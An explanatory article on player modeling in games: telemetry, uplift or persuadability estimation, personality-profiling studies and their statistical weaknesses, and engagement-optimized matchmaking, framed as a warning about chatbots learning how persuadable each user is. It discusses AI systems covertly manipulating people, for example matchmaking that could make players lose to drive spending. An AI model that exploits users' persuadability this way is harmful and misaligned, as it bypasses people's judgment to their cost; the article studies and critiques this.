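# Player modeling in video games and the risk of AI that learns how persuadable each user is

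## How games model players, and what persuadability means

Player modeling means building a computational description of a video-game player from recorded play, to predict what the player will do or to adapt the game. Designers use it to set difficulty and choose levels. Game companies also use it to decide who gets a bonus or a discount, and when. It matters for AI safety because a chatbot that talks with the same person every day produces a similar record, and a system trained on such records might learn how easily it can influence each user.

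### Free-to-play games and their vocabulary

Much of the commercial work happens in free-to-play games, which cost nothing to start and earn money from advertising and in-game purchases. In the slot-machine game Slotomania, for example, players spin with virtual coins, and can buy more with a card, but the coins pay out no real money. Its owner, Playtika, runs 27 mobile games. According to Playtika's *2025 Annual Report*, 4.4% of its players bought something on an average day in 2025, up from 3.8% the year before. The year's revenue of $2.76 billion works out to roughly $20 a day for each of the 370,000 players who paid on an average day, against $0.89 for players as a whole. Playtika lists among its business risks its reliance for most of its revenue on a small percentage of users, the heavy spenders the industry calls "whales".

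Some games sell loot boxes, whose contents are random. The player learns only after paying whether the box holds a rare item or a common one.

Telemetry is the automatic record of a player's actions, timings and purchases. Each copy of the game sends logs to a database, and analysts turn the raw entries into metrics, as *A Comparison of Methods for Player Clustering via Behavioral Telemetry* (2014) explains. One of the most common uses of telemetry is to predict churn, which means stopping play for a set period, such as seven days. Players who churn see no advertisements and buy nothing, so companies want a warning before it happens.

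Dynamic difficulty adjustment (DDA) changes a game's difficulty during play to suit the player. Sepulveda, Besoain and Barriga (2020), in *Exploring Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Videogames*, describe how to build it. The developer picks a few indicators of how well the player is doing, usually three to five, and finds the expected value of each, ideally from test players who enjoyed the game. The game then divides the player's current value by the expected one. With a tolerance of 0.2, it changes nothing if the result is between 0.8 and 1.2. A player who has killed 7 enemies when the expected number is 10 scores 0.7, which means the game is too hard for them, so it might weaken the next enemies or have one drop a health potion. Sepulveda and colleagues say the biggest challenge is keeping the player from noticing, and they advise making changes while the player's character is dead or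 the scene is changing. They present DDA mainly as a way to keep games fun, but they also mention its potential effect on retention and monetisation, which companies have since tested on live games.

### The modeling loop

Dynamic difficulty adjustment (DDA) and personalised offers follow the same cycle. The software records play, infers something about the player, chooses an intervention, measures the response and updates the model.

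*Multi-Treatment Multi-Task Uplift Modeling for Enhancing User Growth* (Wei, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that gives bonuses to players on a gaming platform with millions of users, run by the Chinese company Tencent. The system records about 700 features per player, covering a fixed profile and recent gaming history. A neural network uses these features to estimate how active the player will be without a bonus and how much a bonus would change that. The system groups players by the estimated change, and the game server decides whether to give each group a bonus and which kind. The responses of interest are whether the player logs in the next day and whether the player plays more games over the next seven days.

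Engineers can update the model in batches by retraining it on fresh responses, or the model can update continuously. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a 2020 design that updates continuously using a multi-armed bandit, an algorithm that keeps trying several options while shifting towards those that have worked. The algorithm therefore gathers data about the player while adapting the game.

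A game company can do all of this with ordinary software. Playtika's filing lists software for creating and deploying personalised content in real time, and a tool for planning and analysing A/B tests, in which random groups of players get different versions of a game.

### Three different predictions

The inference step can aim at quite different things, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

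A model can predict what a player will do, such as leave, buy, or make a particular move, without a theory of the person. Luo and colleagues report that Maia4All, a chess system, adapts to an individual from as few as 800 positions, about 20 games, and then predicts that person's moves correctly 53.2% of the time. A model given only the player's skill level was correct about 51.4% of the time, so adapting to the individual improved accuracy slightly. Nothing inside the system has to correspond to a named trait such as boldness.

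A model may instead estimate what the player is like. Inferring lasting traits, such as personality, is called player profiling, and laboratory studies have tested how far play reveals them. Other models estimate preferences, motives or feelings. *Your Gameplay Says It All* (2019) distinguishes predicting what a player would do from predicting what a player would feel. In *Uma metodologia para modelagem de jogadores baseada em aprendizado de máquina*, Machado (2013) trained classifiers on matches of the strategy game Civilization IV between computer-controlled players, whose preferences are defined in the game's code. Each preference was framed as a yes-or-no question. When applied to human players, some of the classifiers were right more than 60% of the time for most preferences.

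*Upgrading the protection of children from manipulative and addictive strategies* (2022) describes the commercial version of this division. "Shallow" profiling has to identify the players likely to quit or buy as fast as possible, while "deep" profiling searches the same behaviour for links with psychology. Deep profiling is much harder to validate. Luo and colleagues point out that an estimate of how cautiously someone plays might predict that they avoid fights even if it doesn't reflect any stable trait. A crude profile might also lead to good choices of level for players while being wrong about them, so better results don't prove that the profile is accurate.

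The remaining prediction is how an intervention changes what the player does. We can know that a player will probably quit without knowing whether a gift would keep them, since some people have already made up their minds. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) cites a 2018 study by Ascarza in which a customer-retention programme aimed at the customers most likely to leave did considerably worse than one aimed at those whose behaviour it was most likely to change.

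### Persuadability

Purchase propensity is the probability that a person buys, whatever the reason. Persuadability is how much a given message, offer or design changes a person's behaviour or belief, compared with its absence. For a purchase, it is a difference between two probabilities:

$$P(\text{buy} \mid \text{offer}, x) - P(\text{buy} \mid \text{no offer}, x)$$

Here $x$ is what the company knows about the person, such as hours played and past purchases. Marketing researchers call the quantity "uplift", and statisticians call it a conditional average treatment effect. It depends on both the person and the offer, so somebody who ignores discounts may respond strongly to a reminder.

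The two probabilities are for what would happen if the company made the offer and if it withheld it. Ordinary sales records can give a badly wrong estimate of the offer's effect. Suppose a company sends an offer only to its keenest players, who buy 20% of the time with or without it, while everyone else buys 5% of the time. The records will show a gap of 15 percentage points between players who got the offer and players who did not, even though the offer had no effect. Adding keenness to $x$ would not fix the estimate, because every keen player got the offer, which leaves no similar players to compare them with. The company has to make the offer to some players and withhold it from others like them.

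Random assignment is the cleanest way to do that. Athey and colleagues explain why using potential outcomes. Each person has one outcome with the treatment, $Y(1)$, and one without, $Y(0)$, and the persuadability of people with characteristics $x$ is the average of $Y(1) - Y(0)$ among them. Nobody observes both outcomes for the same person at the same moment. But if the treatment is assigned at random, it is unrelated to how people would have responded, so the untreated people with characteristics $x$ show how the treated ones would have behaved, on average, without it. Subtracting the buying rate of the untreated people from that of the treated people then estimates the effect.

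The result is still an average over people who look alike in the data. A game that makes offers every day could get closer to estimating the effect on one player by varying that player's offers over time, although yesterday's offer may affect today's response. *Affordable Uplift* (2019) notes that randomising costs money, because the company withholds offers from some customers it would normally target and spends on others it would not. Companies often run A/B tests to learn whether a campaign works overall, but much less often to estimate effects for individuals.

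Two imaginary players show why the distinction matters.

| | Buys without the offer | Buys with the offer | Persuadability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 40% | 41% | 1 point |
| Player B | 2% | 12% | 10 points |

A company that ranks players by propensity picks A, while one that ranks them by persuadability picks B. Across 100 such occasions, the offer brings one extra purchase from A and ten from B. If the offer is a discount, picking A is even worse, because A would have made 40 of the 41 purchases at full price.

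Wei and colleagues observe in the Tencent data that very active users may keep playing whether or not they get a bonus, while less active ones are more likely to play the next game when the bonus is larger. They trained a network on more than 10 million samples from trials that assigned bonuses at random, and it ranked users by estimated effect better than nine existing methods did. This is persuadability modeling in a working games business, though the outcomes were logins and games played, and the paper doesn't report how the deployed system affected spending.

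The same data are relevant to the personalisation effect, which is the extra influence gained by fitting a message or offer to each person instead of giving everyone the single best one. Giving any bonus raised the estimated response by 0.055 on average, and the choice between two types of bonus added much less. Opposite responses can cancel out in an average, so these results do not show how much would be gained by matching the bonus to the person.

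Athey and colleagues tested how the two rankings differ in practice outside games, in a trial with over 53,000 college students in New York. Text and email reminders to renew financial aid raised the share who filed on time by 6.4 percentage points in 2017, from a base of 37%, and by 12.1 points in 2018. Students with a middling chance of filing responded best, and those most likely to file also responded fairly well. Sending reminders to the students least likely to file, who might seem to need them most, was a very poor policy.

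The pattern follows from a simple model that performed well in that trial, in which the treatment multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. If the factor is two, a 1% chance rises to about 2%, a 10% chance to 18%, a 50% chance to 67%, and a 95% chance to 97%, so people with middling chances move most. A and B don't fit this model, because the offer barely changes A's odds but multiplies B's almost sevenfold.

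In the model, propensity is also a decent guide to the effect when hardly anyone buys, because everyone is then at the low end of the scale, where a higher chance of buying goes with a larger effect. Fernández-Loría and Loría (2025) make a more general argument in *The Amenability Framework*. They use "amenability" for a person's underlying proclivity to be influenced by an intervention, and argue that interest in a product often reveals it. Direct estimates of the effect can be very noisy, because an advertising campaign might sway only 200 or 300 people in every 100,000. In their advertising data, predictive scores ranked people by effect better than the effect estimates did. A company that has never run an experiment may therefore still have a usable list of its most persuadable customers, even though it doesn't know how persuadable any of them is.

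### When persuasion becomes manipulation

The table doesn't show whether the offer manipulated B. The ten extra purchases might come from a fair discount on something B had wanted for weeks, or from a false countdown clock or an offer timed for the minute after a frustrating loss. A's one-point difference doesn't show that the company never manipulated A, since earlier manipulation may have helped build A's habit of buying 40% of the time.

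Manipulability is narrower than persuadability. It is susceptibility to persuasion that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment and leads them towards choices they would not endorse on reflection. Current AI-safety work uses both parts of this definition. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes manipulation by its means, which deliberately circumvent or degrade the target's capacity to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts manipulation with honest, rational argument that leaves people authentically endorsing their new beliefs.

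Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give a fuller account, made for cases where no designer meant the system to manipulate anyone. It has four elements:

- **Incentive.** Influencing people increases the reward that the system receives in training. A program that earns reward for purchases has an incentive to change whatever in the player leads to purchases.
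- **Intent.** The system behaves as though it were planning how its actions serve its objective. This makes no claim about consciousness; it separates a systematic pattern from an accident, such as a manipulative offer that comes up once during random exploration.
- **Covertness.** The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences, and so cannot consent or resist.
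- **Harm.** The influence leaves the person worse off than they would otherwise have been.

Carroll and colleagues do not offer these as a finished definition. They think covertness, for example, is probably necessary for manipulation, but they find no general answer to what must stay hidden: the system's decision procedure, how engineers trained it, or the fact that it is operating at all. DDA is covert by design, yet many players might approve of it if asked. An offer that openly plays on a player's fear of losing a winning streak hides little but may still exploit a weakness. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) raises the same objection to definitions based on hidden influence, that they cover many harmless cases and miss some important ones.

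Carroll and colleagues discuss asking people directly as one remedy. A platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how their habits have changed. A purchase log doesn't contain this information. Carroll and colleagues add that a platform's own interests may conflict with the answers.

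## Laboratory studies that infer personality from play

To test whether play reveals personality, researchers need a separate measure of it. Most use a questionnaire for the Big Five, the most widely accepted model of personality, which scores people on openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Volunteers answer the questionnaire and play for up to an hour, and the researchers look for links between the personality scores and the telemetry.

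Laboratory studies usually express the link between play and personality as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with the other, so a correlation of 0.5 accounts for 25% and one of 0.1 for 1%. Small correlations are of little use for judging individuals. If a game variable correlates 0.2 with a trait, guesses based on it about whether each player is above or below the median will be right about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

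### Chance findings in small studies

For *Games as Personality Profiling Tools* (2011), van Lankveld, Spronck and colleagues built a one-hour scenario in the role-playing game Neverwinter Nights. The player goes to a village on an errand, finds a poisoned shopkeeper, asks a sage for advice and goes to a cave to stop the poisoning. Along the way, the player can chat with villagers or take on side quests, such as sending a child home before she is poisoned too. The software counted each conversation choice and each time the player passed through particular spots. These counts, along with totals for areas and characters, gave 275 variables for each of 44 people.

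Van Lankveld and colleagues reported 189 statistically significant correlations across all five traits, mostly between 0.25 and 0.55 in size. Conscientious players, for example, tended to complete the side quests. The team concluded that they could estimate personality accurately from the game variables, but they did not test this by predicting the scores of new players.

With 275 variables and five traits, there are 1,375 correlations to test. A correlation is significant at the 5% level if one at least that strong would occur by chance less than 5% of the time when no real link exists. About 69 of the 1,375 would therefore be significant even if play had nothing to do with personality. The team did not correct for testing so many correlations.

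The threshold they used was also more lenient than it looks. With 44 people, an ordinary 5% test requires a correlation of about 0.30 in either direction. The smallest correlations they counted were about 0.25, the cut-off for a one-sided test, which is meant for researchers who have predicted the direction in advance. Counting both positive and negative correlations at that cut-off lets 10% through by chance, or about 138.

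Spronck, Balemans and van Lankveld (2012), in *Player Profiling with Fallout 3*, ran a similar study with 36 students, 192 variables and the opening of a commercial game. They also used one-sided tests, so chance alone would produce about 96 significant results among their 960 correlations, and they found 101.

| Significant correlations | Neverwinter Nights | Fallout 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 101 | 20 |
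| Conscientiousness | 33 | 14 |
| Extraversion | 24 | 24 |
| Agreeableness | 15 | 20 |
| Neuroticism | 16 | 23 |
| Expected by chance, per trait | about 28 | about 19 |

Only openness in Neverwinter Nights stands out, with 91 of its 101 correlations negative. People who scored high on openness moved around less and talked less. They also spent less time in the game, which lowers nearly every count, so the 101 results may amount to a single finding. In Fallout 3, most of the openness correlations were positive. Spronck and colleagues reconcile the two studies by suggesting that open people explore quickly.

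The simplest way to correct for multiple testing is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. In the Neverwinter Nights study, a correlation would then have to reach about 0.58 to be significant, and the largest was 0.55. The correction is very strict when variables overlap as much as these do, so missing the threshold doesn't prove there was no link.

Spronck and colleagues also fitted equations that combine several game variables to reproduce each trait score. The one for neuroticism used 23 variables and reproduced the scores of all 36 students perfectly. This perfect fit is suspect because an equation with enough adjustable weights can match any 36 numbers, and the software had 192 variables to choose from. Such an equation fits chance patterns in the sample and may fail on new players, a problem known as overfitting. The researchers acknowledge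 that their correlations are probably overfitted but still conclude that game observations can yield a valid personality profile.

Predicting how someone behaves outside the game is a tougher test of a game-based profile. For the doctoral thesis *Quantifying individual player differences*, Van Lankveld (2013) had 37 new people play the Neverwinter Nights scenario and sit for a filmed interview, which a rater scored for signs of each trait. An equation fitted to about 80 players from both experiments matched their questionnaire scores well, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.88. Its correlations with the interview scores ranged from −0.05 to 0.23, and none was significant. The questionnaire did no better at predicting the interview scores, and those scores were unreliable, so the test may have failed for reasons unrelated to the game.

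### Predicting players the model has not seen

Researchers can guard against overfitting by fitting a model to some players and then predicting the scores of the others. *Modeling Individual Differences through Frequent Pattern Mining on Role-Playing Game Actions* (Chen, Seif El-Nasr and colleagues, 2015) used this method with 64 people who played an hour-long custom scenario made with the engine of Fallout: New Vegas. The researchers suspected that action totals lose information, since two players can do the same things in a different order. So their software searched for sequences of actions that between 40% and 70% of players had performed, and found 5,304.

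For each trait, the researchers kept only the 17 to 23 people with clearly high or low scores. They trained a classifier on all but one of these people, predicted whether the remaining person scored high or low, and repeated this for each person. The error rates looked promising for extraversion (26%), neuroticism (28%) and conscientiousness (29%). For openness and agreeableness, the classifier did about as well as guessing.

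Chen and colleagues then ran the whole procedure 1,000 times with traits reassigned to players at random, to remove any real link between traits and play. The scrambled data often gave error rates just as low. One reason is that the team tried several classifier settings and chose the one with the lowest error, which makes the error rate look better than it should, even when each prediction is for a player left out of training. The team rejected all its personality models and kept only a model that predicted whether someone was an experienced role-player, with a 25% error rate. For example, 25 of the 35 experienced players followed a sequence that led to an out-of-the-way mine, compared with 6 of the 29 others.

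*Modeling Individual Differences in Game Behavior using HMM* (Bunian, Canossa and colleagues, 2017) analysed 66 people from the same project. The researchers used a hidden Markov model, which treats each action as a sign of an unseen state, such as exploring or being hostile, and estimates when the player moves between states. They divided the players into three groups and predicted the results for each group from the other two. Their classifier placed people above or below average with 54% to 59% accuracy on the five traits and 70% on game expertise. With 66 people, even 59% is hard to distinguish from chance.

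Habibi, Pfau and Seif El-Nasr (2023), in *Modeling Player Personality Factors from In-Game Behavior and Affective Expression*, returned to this data set with 62 players and seven questionnaires, which covered the Big Five and traits such as aggression and resilience. They trained one set of models on actions, such as sneaking or looting, and another on the emotional tone of the dialogue options players chose. They trained each model on 80% of the players and used it to predict the questionnaire scores of the other 20%, about 12 people.

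The best action model accounted for 33% of the variation in openness, and the best dialogue model for 46% of the variation in a preference for complex explanations of behaviour. These figures are weak evidence, since one unusual person among 12 can change them greatly. Habibi and colleagues tried many outcomes, including single questionnaire items such as "speaks quickly", and reported only the most accurate results. Of the Big Five, only openness appears among the action results and only agreeableness among the dialogue results. Chen and colleagues could not predict openness better than chance from the same project's data, and Bunian and colleagues reached only 54% on it.

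Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested so many outcomes that some correlations were likely to be significant by chance, that they did not correct for this, and that they had no baseline for comparison. Some results made no sense to them, such as a link between looting fewer items and verbal aggression. They planned to collect data from millions of players with an industrial partner, and accept that these data could disprove their findings. They also mistakenly list the error rates from Chen and colleagues' earlier work as accuracies.

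### Games designed to expose a trait

Most of these researchers recorded whatever players did and searched the data for signs of personality traits. Another approach is to design situations that should reveal a given trait. For the 2013 thesis, van Lankveld tested 39 people on a Neverwinter Nights scenario with 21 such situations, all designed to measure extraversion. Before meeting the king, for instance, the player chooses a black, red or multicoloured suit, and excitement-seekers should pick the most colourful.

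Correlating the 21 situations with seven scores for extraversion and its components gave 147 correlations, of which 24 were significant. Van Lankveld estimated that about seven would be false positives, but the cut-off again matches a one-sided test, which would raise that number to about 15. Seven of the 24 were the opposite of what was predicted, with extraverts choosing duller clothes and more often turning down a guard's offer to accompany them across a courtyard.

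The dissertation *Using Serious Games to Predict the Users' Personality in Recommender Systems* describes two mini-games built to detect achievement-striving and caution. Players' behaviour in the games correlated with anger, friendliness, adventurousness, cheerfulness and excitement-seeking, but not directly with achievement-striving.

Pereira Santos, Hutchinson and colleagues had more success with simpler signals in *Profiling personality traits with games* (2019). In two studies, players' use of hints and their ratings of their own performance at the end of a level correlated with self-esteem and need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. An earlier paper by the same team, *Measuring self esteem with games*, reports sample sizes of 98 and 85 for its two phases. Self-esteem had no effect on how well people played a platform game, but it correlated with how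 well they thought they had played. A self-rating is close to a questionnaire item, so this result is stronger evidence that a game can slip in a question about the self than that the way people play reveals their self-esteem.

### Thousands of Battlefield players

Tekofsky's (2017) Tilburg University thesis, *You are who you play you are*, tested the idea on a far larger scale. Through a website, 13,376 players of the military shooter Battlefield 3 took a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and gave access to their game statistics. A change in the database's format during collection made about 4,000 entries unusable, and further exclusions left 5,426 players for analysis. The 170 variables included kills per death, choice of weapon and time spent on each type of vehicle.

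After a Bonferroni correction, 58 of the 850 correlations between variables and traits were significant. None exceeded 0.2, and they formed no meaningful pattern, so Tekofsky concluded that personality and play style were unrelated in this game.

Four years earlier, in *PsyOps*, Tekofsky, Spronck and colleagues had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same data. They analysed 6,373 of the players without a correction and found 311 significant correlations out of 865, where chance would give about 43. They took this as evidence that personality is linked to play, although only four of the correlations exceeded 0.1.

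Both analyses suggest that the links are real but tiny. In a sample of 5,426, a correlation only had to reach about 0.055 to pass the Bonferroni correction, and nearly 800 of the 850 correlations were smaller. Some of the rest may reflect age, since older players in the sample were slower and more conscientious. If a trait correlates 0.20 with age and kill rate correlates −0.37 with age, the trait and kill rate will correlate about −0.07 even if nothing else connects them.

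The results for age also show that the telemetry was not just noise. Using about 9,300 players from the same collection, Tekofsky found that 46 play variables together accounted for 46% of the variation in age, while the best single variable accounted for about 17%. Tekofsky correlated personality with play one variable at a time, so a model that combined the variables might likewise have predicted personality somewhat better than the individual correlations suggest.

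Laboratory studies of a few dozen people found correlations of 0.3 to 0.5, while almost none exceeded 0.1 among thousands of Battlefield players. Sample size explains much of the difference. In a study of 44 people, a correlation below 0.25 is not significant even on the lenient test. If the true correlation is 0.1, most studies of that size will miss it, and any that detect it will report at least 0.25. When researchers search hundreds of variables, they are almost certain to find some of these exaggerated results.

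Publication bias, the tendency for positive results to get published more easily, would make the exaggeration worse. Nobody knows how many failed attempts at profiling went unpublished, but there is selection even in the published work. Habibi and colleagues printed only their best predictions, and van Lankveld's unsuccessful interview test is in an appendix.

Tekofsky proposes other explanations. The laboratory games recorded moment-to-moment choices, including what players said to characters, while the Battlefield data were lifetime totals, which might hide the effects of personality. A 2015 study by Canossa and colleagues supports this. Among 41 students playing the Fallout: New Vegas scenario, correlations were stronger when the analysis used narrower traits and took account of the situation in the game. However, Chen and colleagues kept the order of every action and still predicted personality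 no better than chance, although they had so few people per trait that they could have missed a modest effect.

Genre might matter as well, since a shooter gives players few chances to be kind or rude. But correlations were also small in World of Warcraft, a role-playing game, where Yee and colleagues studied 1,040 players in 2011 and found none above 0.17. They considered the link between personality and play robust, while Tekofsky found correlations of similar size and concluded that there was no link. The two studies differ largely in how big they think a correlation has to be to matter. Correlations this small are not much use on their own for profiling individuals. None of these studies has detailed choices from thousands of people in a role-playing game, data that could settle the question.

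### Adding language to telemetry

Players can take the same action for different motives. Starace and Soule (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Multi-modal Approaches to Complex Player Profile Classification*, tested whether text would help distinguish those motives. They sorted players of a text-based dungeon game into 36 profiles, each combining one of nine moral alignments, such as "lawful good", with one of four motivations (safety, speed, wanderlust or wealth). The players in all 19,413 sessions were language models simulating people.

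A classifier that used only totals and ratios of actions identified the right profile 10.4% of the time, against 2.8% for random guessing. Starace and Soule then tried a neural network that processed each session in order, along with the game's text descriptions of rooms and actions. At first the text made up almost 97% of the input, and the network did no better than guessing because it memorised descriptions instead of learning how players behaved. Accuracy rose to 22.8% after they reduced the share of text, added more detailed measures of behaviour and changed the network's design.

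The researchers attribute the gain partly to language, but the better classifier also had the order of events and far more information about behaviour, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the text. The network identified motivation correctly 75% of the time but moral alignment only 30% of the time. Helping a merchant could be kindness or preparation for a betrayal.

Starace and Soule conclude that to build fine-grained profiles, games will need to talk with their players and ask for reasons. This is plausible, but their study did not directly test whether traits can be inferred from conversation, because its text came from the game and not from the player. Experiments on chatbots have tested this. Starace and Soule also caution that a language model acting out a profile may be more consistent than a person.

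### From a trait to a way of influencing someone

Even if a company could measure a player's personality perfectly, it would not know how to use that information. A limited-time offer might push a player high in neuroticism into buying, or it might irritate them into quitting. Finding out would take a randomised trial of the offer on both neurotic and calmer players, and none of these profiling studies included one. They measured players' personalities and how they played, without trying to change anyone's behaviour.

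Habibi and colleagues cite a study by Volkmar and colleagues (2019) that matched in-game achievements to types of player and found that a good match improved the players' experience. Enjoying a game more is very different from spending more on it or acting against one's own judgment.

Each step of inference also adds error. If a profile built from play correlates 0.2 with the true trait, and the trait correlates 0.3 with how strongly people respond to an offer, the profile will correlate only 0.06 with the response, unless play also predicts the response in some other way.

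The weakness of personality profiling offers players little protection, because companies can estimate players' responses without it. Habibi and colleagues warn that models of personality could help companies take advantage of purchasing patterns or reinforce addictive tendencies, but a company does not need a personality score for either. Tencent's bonus system estimated players' responses directly, without first inferring traits such as extraversion.

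## Matchmaking algorithms and patents for steering purchases

Game companies can also influence players by choosing their opponents. In competitive online games, a matchmaking system decides who plays whom, usually by pairing players of similar skill so that matches are close. Researchers at the publisher Electronic Arts (EA) and two American universities proposed pairing players so that as many as possible keep playing, a method they called Engagement Optimized Matchmaking (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017, *EOMM*). It uses skill ratings and records of recent play and, like Tencent's bonus system, needs no estimate of anyone's personality.

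### Churn after a win or a loss

Chen and colleagues first used records from a popular EA game to sort players by their last three results (W for a win, L for a loss, D for a draw) and calculate how many in each group then stopped playing for seven days.

| Last three results | Stopped playing for seven days |
|---|---|
| DLW, LLW, LDW, DDD | 2.6% to 2.7% |
| WWW | 3.7% |
| DLL, LWL, LDL | 4.6% to 4.7% |
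| WWL | 4.9% |
| LLL | 5.1% |

The last letter almost certainly stands for the latest match, though they don't explain the order. The combinations with a risk above 4% are exactly those that end in a loss. If the first letter were the latest match, LLW and LLL would differ only in the oldest of the three results, which could hardly double the risk.

Winning lowers churn risk more for players who have lost twice than for players who have won twice. After two losses, a player's churn risk is 5.1% if they lose again and about 2.65% if they win, a gap of 2.45 percentage points. After two wins, the risk is 4.9% if they lose and 3.7% if they win again, a gap of 1.2 points.

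If these two players meet and the one who has been losing wins, their risks add up to about 2.65% + 4.9% = 7.55%. If the player who has been winning wins again, the sum is 3.7% + 5.1% = 8.8%. This comparison leaves out draws because the table has no matching figures for them. To keep the sum low, a matchmaking system should look for matches that the player on a losing streak will probably win. It can do this without interfering in the match itself, by finding a less skilled opponent who is on a winning streak.

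This reasoning assumes that winning causes the whole difference between churn after a loss and churn after a win. The table can't establish that, because wins weren't assigned at random. People who lose three times in a row may be less skilled or less keen, and might have been more likely to leave anyway. If the game already paired players of similar skill, luck would have decided many of the matches, and the estimate might be roughly right.

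### From one pair to a whole pool

The full method replaces the last three results with a "player state", a collection of features such as skill, how often the person plays, recent performance and when they installed the game. For each possible pair, the system has to predict how likely each player is to churn if the two meet. Chen and colleagues simplify this by assuming that an opponent affects a player's churn only through the result of the match. The expected sum for players $i$ and $j$ is then

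$$\sum_{o} \Pr(o \mid \mu_i, \mu_j)\,\big[c(s_i, o) + c(s_j, \bar{o})\big]$$

Here $o$ is the result for player $i$ (win, loss or draw), and $\bar{o}$ is the same result from player $j$'s side. The skill ratings $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ determine how likely each result is, and $c(s_i, o)$ is the risk that a player in state $s_i$ churns after result $o$.

The simplification makes the model much easier to train, but it ignores how the match went. The system treats a narrow defeat and a humiliating one the same when it predicts what a player will do after the coming match. It may therefore rate matches between unequal players higher than the players themselves would.

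The best opponent for one player may also be the best for several others, so the system considers everyone who is waiting at once. Chen and colleagues represent the players as points, with a line between every two points, and label each line with the pair's expected churn. The system then chooses the set of pairs $\mathcal{M}$ that includes every player exactly once and has the smallest total:

$$\mathcal{M}^* = \arg\min_{\mathcal{M}} \sum_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{M}} \big[c(s_i, s_j) + c(s_j, s_i)\big]$$

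In this formula, $c(s_i, s_j)$ is player $i$'s expected churn risk after meeting player $j$. Mathematicians call this problem minimum weight perfect matching. There are more than $10^{78}$ ways to pair off 100 players, too many for a computer to check, but known algorithms find the best pairing in time that grows at most with the cube of the number of players.

A pool of four players shows how this differs from pairing by skill. Suppose the two strongest players have each lost twice and the two weakest have each won twice. A skill-based system would match the strong players against each other and the weak players against each other. One of the strong players would lose again, and the four churn risks would add up to 16.35%. If each strong player instead faces a weak one and wins 70% of the time, the total falls to 15.85%, which means keeping one extra player for every 800.

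Without draws, every match produces one win, so the system can only influence who gets it. It steers wins towards the players whose risk of quitting falls most when they win, which amounts to ranking people by persuadability. The two weaker players are worse off, because they get matches they will probably lose.

Chen and colleagues also work out when pairing by skill would be the best policy, assuming that churn depends only on the result of the coming match. If two players' combined churn risk is lower after a draw than after a win and a loss, the system should aim for as many draws as possible, and pairing equals should produce them. If the combined risk is higher after a draw, pairing by skill is the worst policy. In EA's data, though, about 20% of matches were draws regardless of the skill gap, so pairing equals wouldn't have produced more of them.

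### What the simulation found

Chen and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on 36.9 million one-on-one matches, which 1.68 million people played in the first half of 2016. They rated each player's skill with Glicko, a system similar to the Elo ratings used in chess. They also trained a model to predict churn, which they redefined for this test as playing no further match within eight hours. The model's inputs were the player's last 10 matches, the gaps between them, the number of matches played over the past month and shorter periods, and the result of the coming match.

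In each round, the software filled a waiting pool with simulated players whose states came from real players. It paired them and drew the results at random using the predicted probabilities. It then used the churn model to randomly select who stopped playing. The researchers compared EOMM with random pairing, pairing by skill, and a deliberately bad method that maximised predicted churn. They ran 10,000 rounds for each pool size and reported the average number of players who stayed.

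| Players in the pool | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EOMM | 51.90 | 104.24 | 157.50 | 209.37 | 261.19 |
| Pairing by skill | 52.52 | 103.96 | 156.05 | 207.43 | 259.24 |
| Random pairing | 51.81 | 103.97 | 156.09 | 207.09 | 259.65 |
| Worst pairing | 51.50 | 103.39 | 154.57 | 206.65 | 258.21 |

In pools of 200 or more, EOMM kept 0.3% to 0.9% more players than pairing by skill, or 0.7% on average. That average leaves out the pool of 100, where pairing by skill kept 1.2% more players than EOMM did. For the two largest pools, Chen and colleagues' text gives gains of 1.1% and 0.6%, but these are actually the gains over random pairing.

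The simulation was bound to favour EOMM because the same churn model chose the pairs and decided who left. It shows how much a company could gain if the model is right, but not whether real players would behave as predicted. Given EOMM's built-in advantage, its shortfall of 0.62 players in the pool of 100 is puzzling. Chen and colleagues suggest that randomness matters more in small pools, but an average over 10,000 rounds should be accurate to about a tenth of a player. An error in the simulation or the table seems more likely.

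Even if the model is right, the choice of opponents made little difference. In the pool of 500, the best method kept only three more players than the worst.

Chen and colleagues calculate that an advantage of 0.7% per round would grow to 15% after 20 rounds, since $1.007^{20} \approx 1.15$. They did not simulate this. Only about 52% of players stayed in each round, and at that rate about two in a million would last the 20 rounds needed for the 15% gain. Keen players would last longer than average, but the gain might not be 0.7% for them. The system would also have fewer losing streaks left to break after it had broken many.

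The simulation's finding that pairing by skill was no better than random pairing may not apply to other games. Activision (2024), the publisher of Call of Duty, loosened skill matching for some North American players in a live test. Those players quit more matches and were less likely to come back than a control group. Activision did not test anything like EOMM, which loosens skill matching selectively.

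EOMM also plans only one match ahead. Researchers later modelled matchmaking as a sequence in which each result influences what players do next, in work that the professional society INFORMS publicised in *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing*. A system that plans this way could accept a higher risk of churn now to reduce it later.

### Changing the objective to spending

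Chen and colleagues say a company could tune the objective to other interests, such as time in the game "or even spending". The method would barely change. A new model would predict how much each player spends after a win or a loss, and the matching algorithm would look for the largest total instead of the smallest. The researchers did not build or test this version.

The effect of matchmaking that maximises spending would depend on what makes players buy. If some players spend more after a defeat, perhaps on a better weapon, the system would make them lose more often. This would happen even if nobody at the company intended it, because the software would be following a pattern in the data. A system that minimises the number of players who quit, by contrast, tends to end losing streaks, which many players would probably welcome.

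The researchers add that the same method could suggest friends on a social network or pair students with online tutors.

### Activision's patents

Activision applied for a patent on matchmaking designed to increase microtransactions, which are small purchases inside a game. It filed provisional applications in July 2014 and published the full application, *System and method for driving microtransactions in multiplayer video games*, in 2016. The US patent office granted the patent in October 2017.

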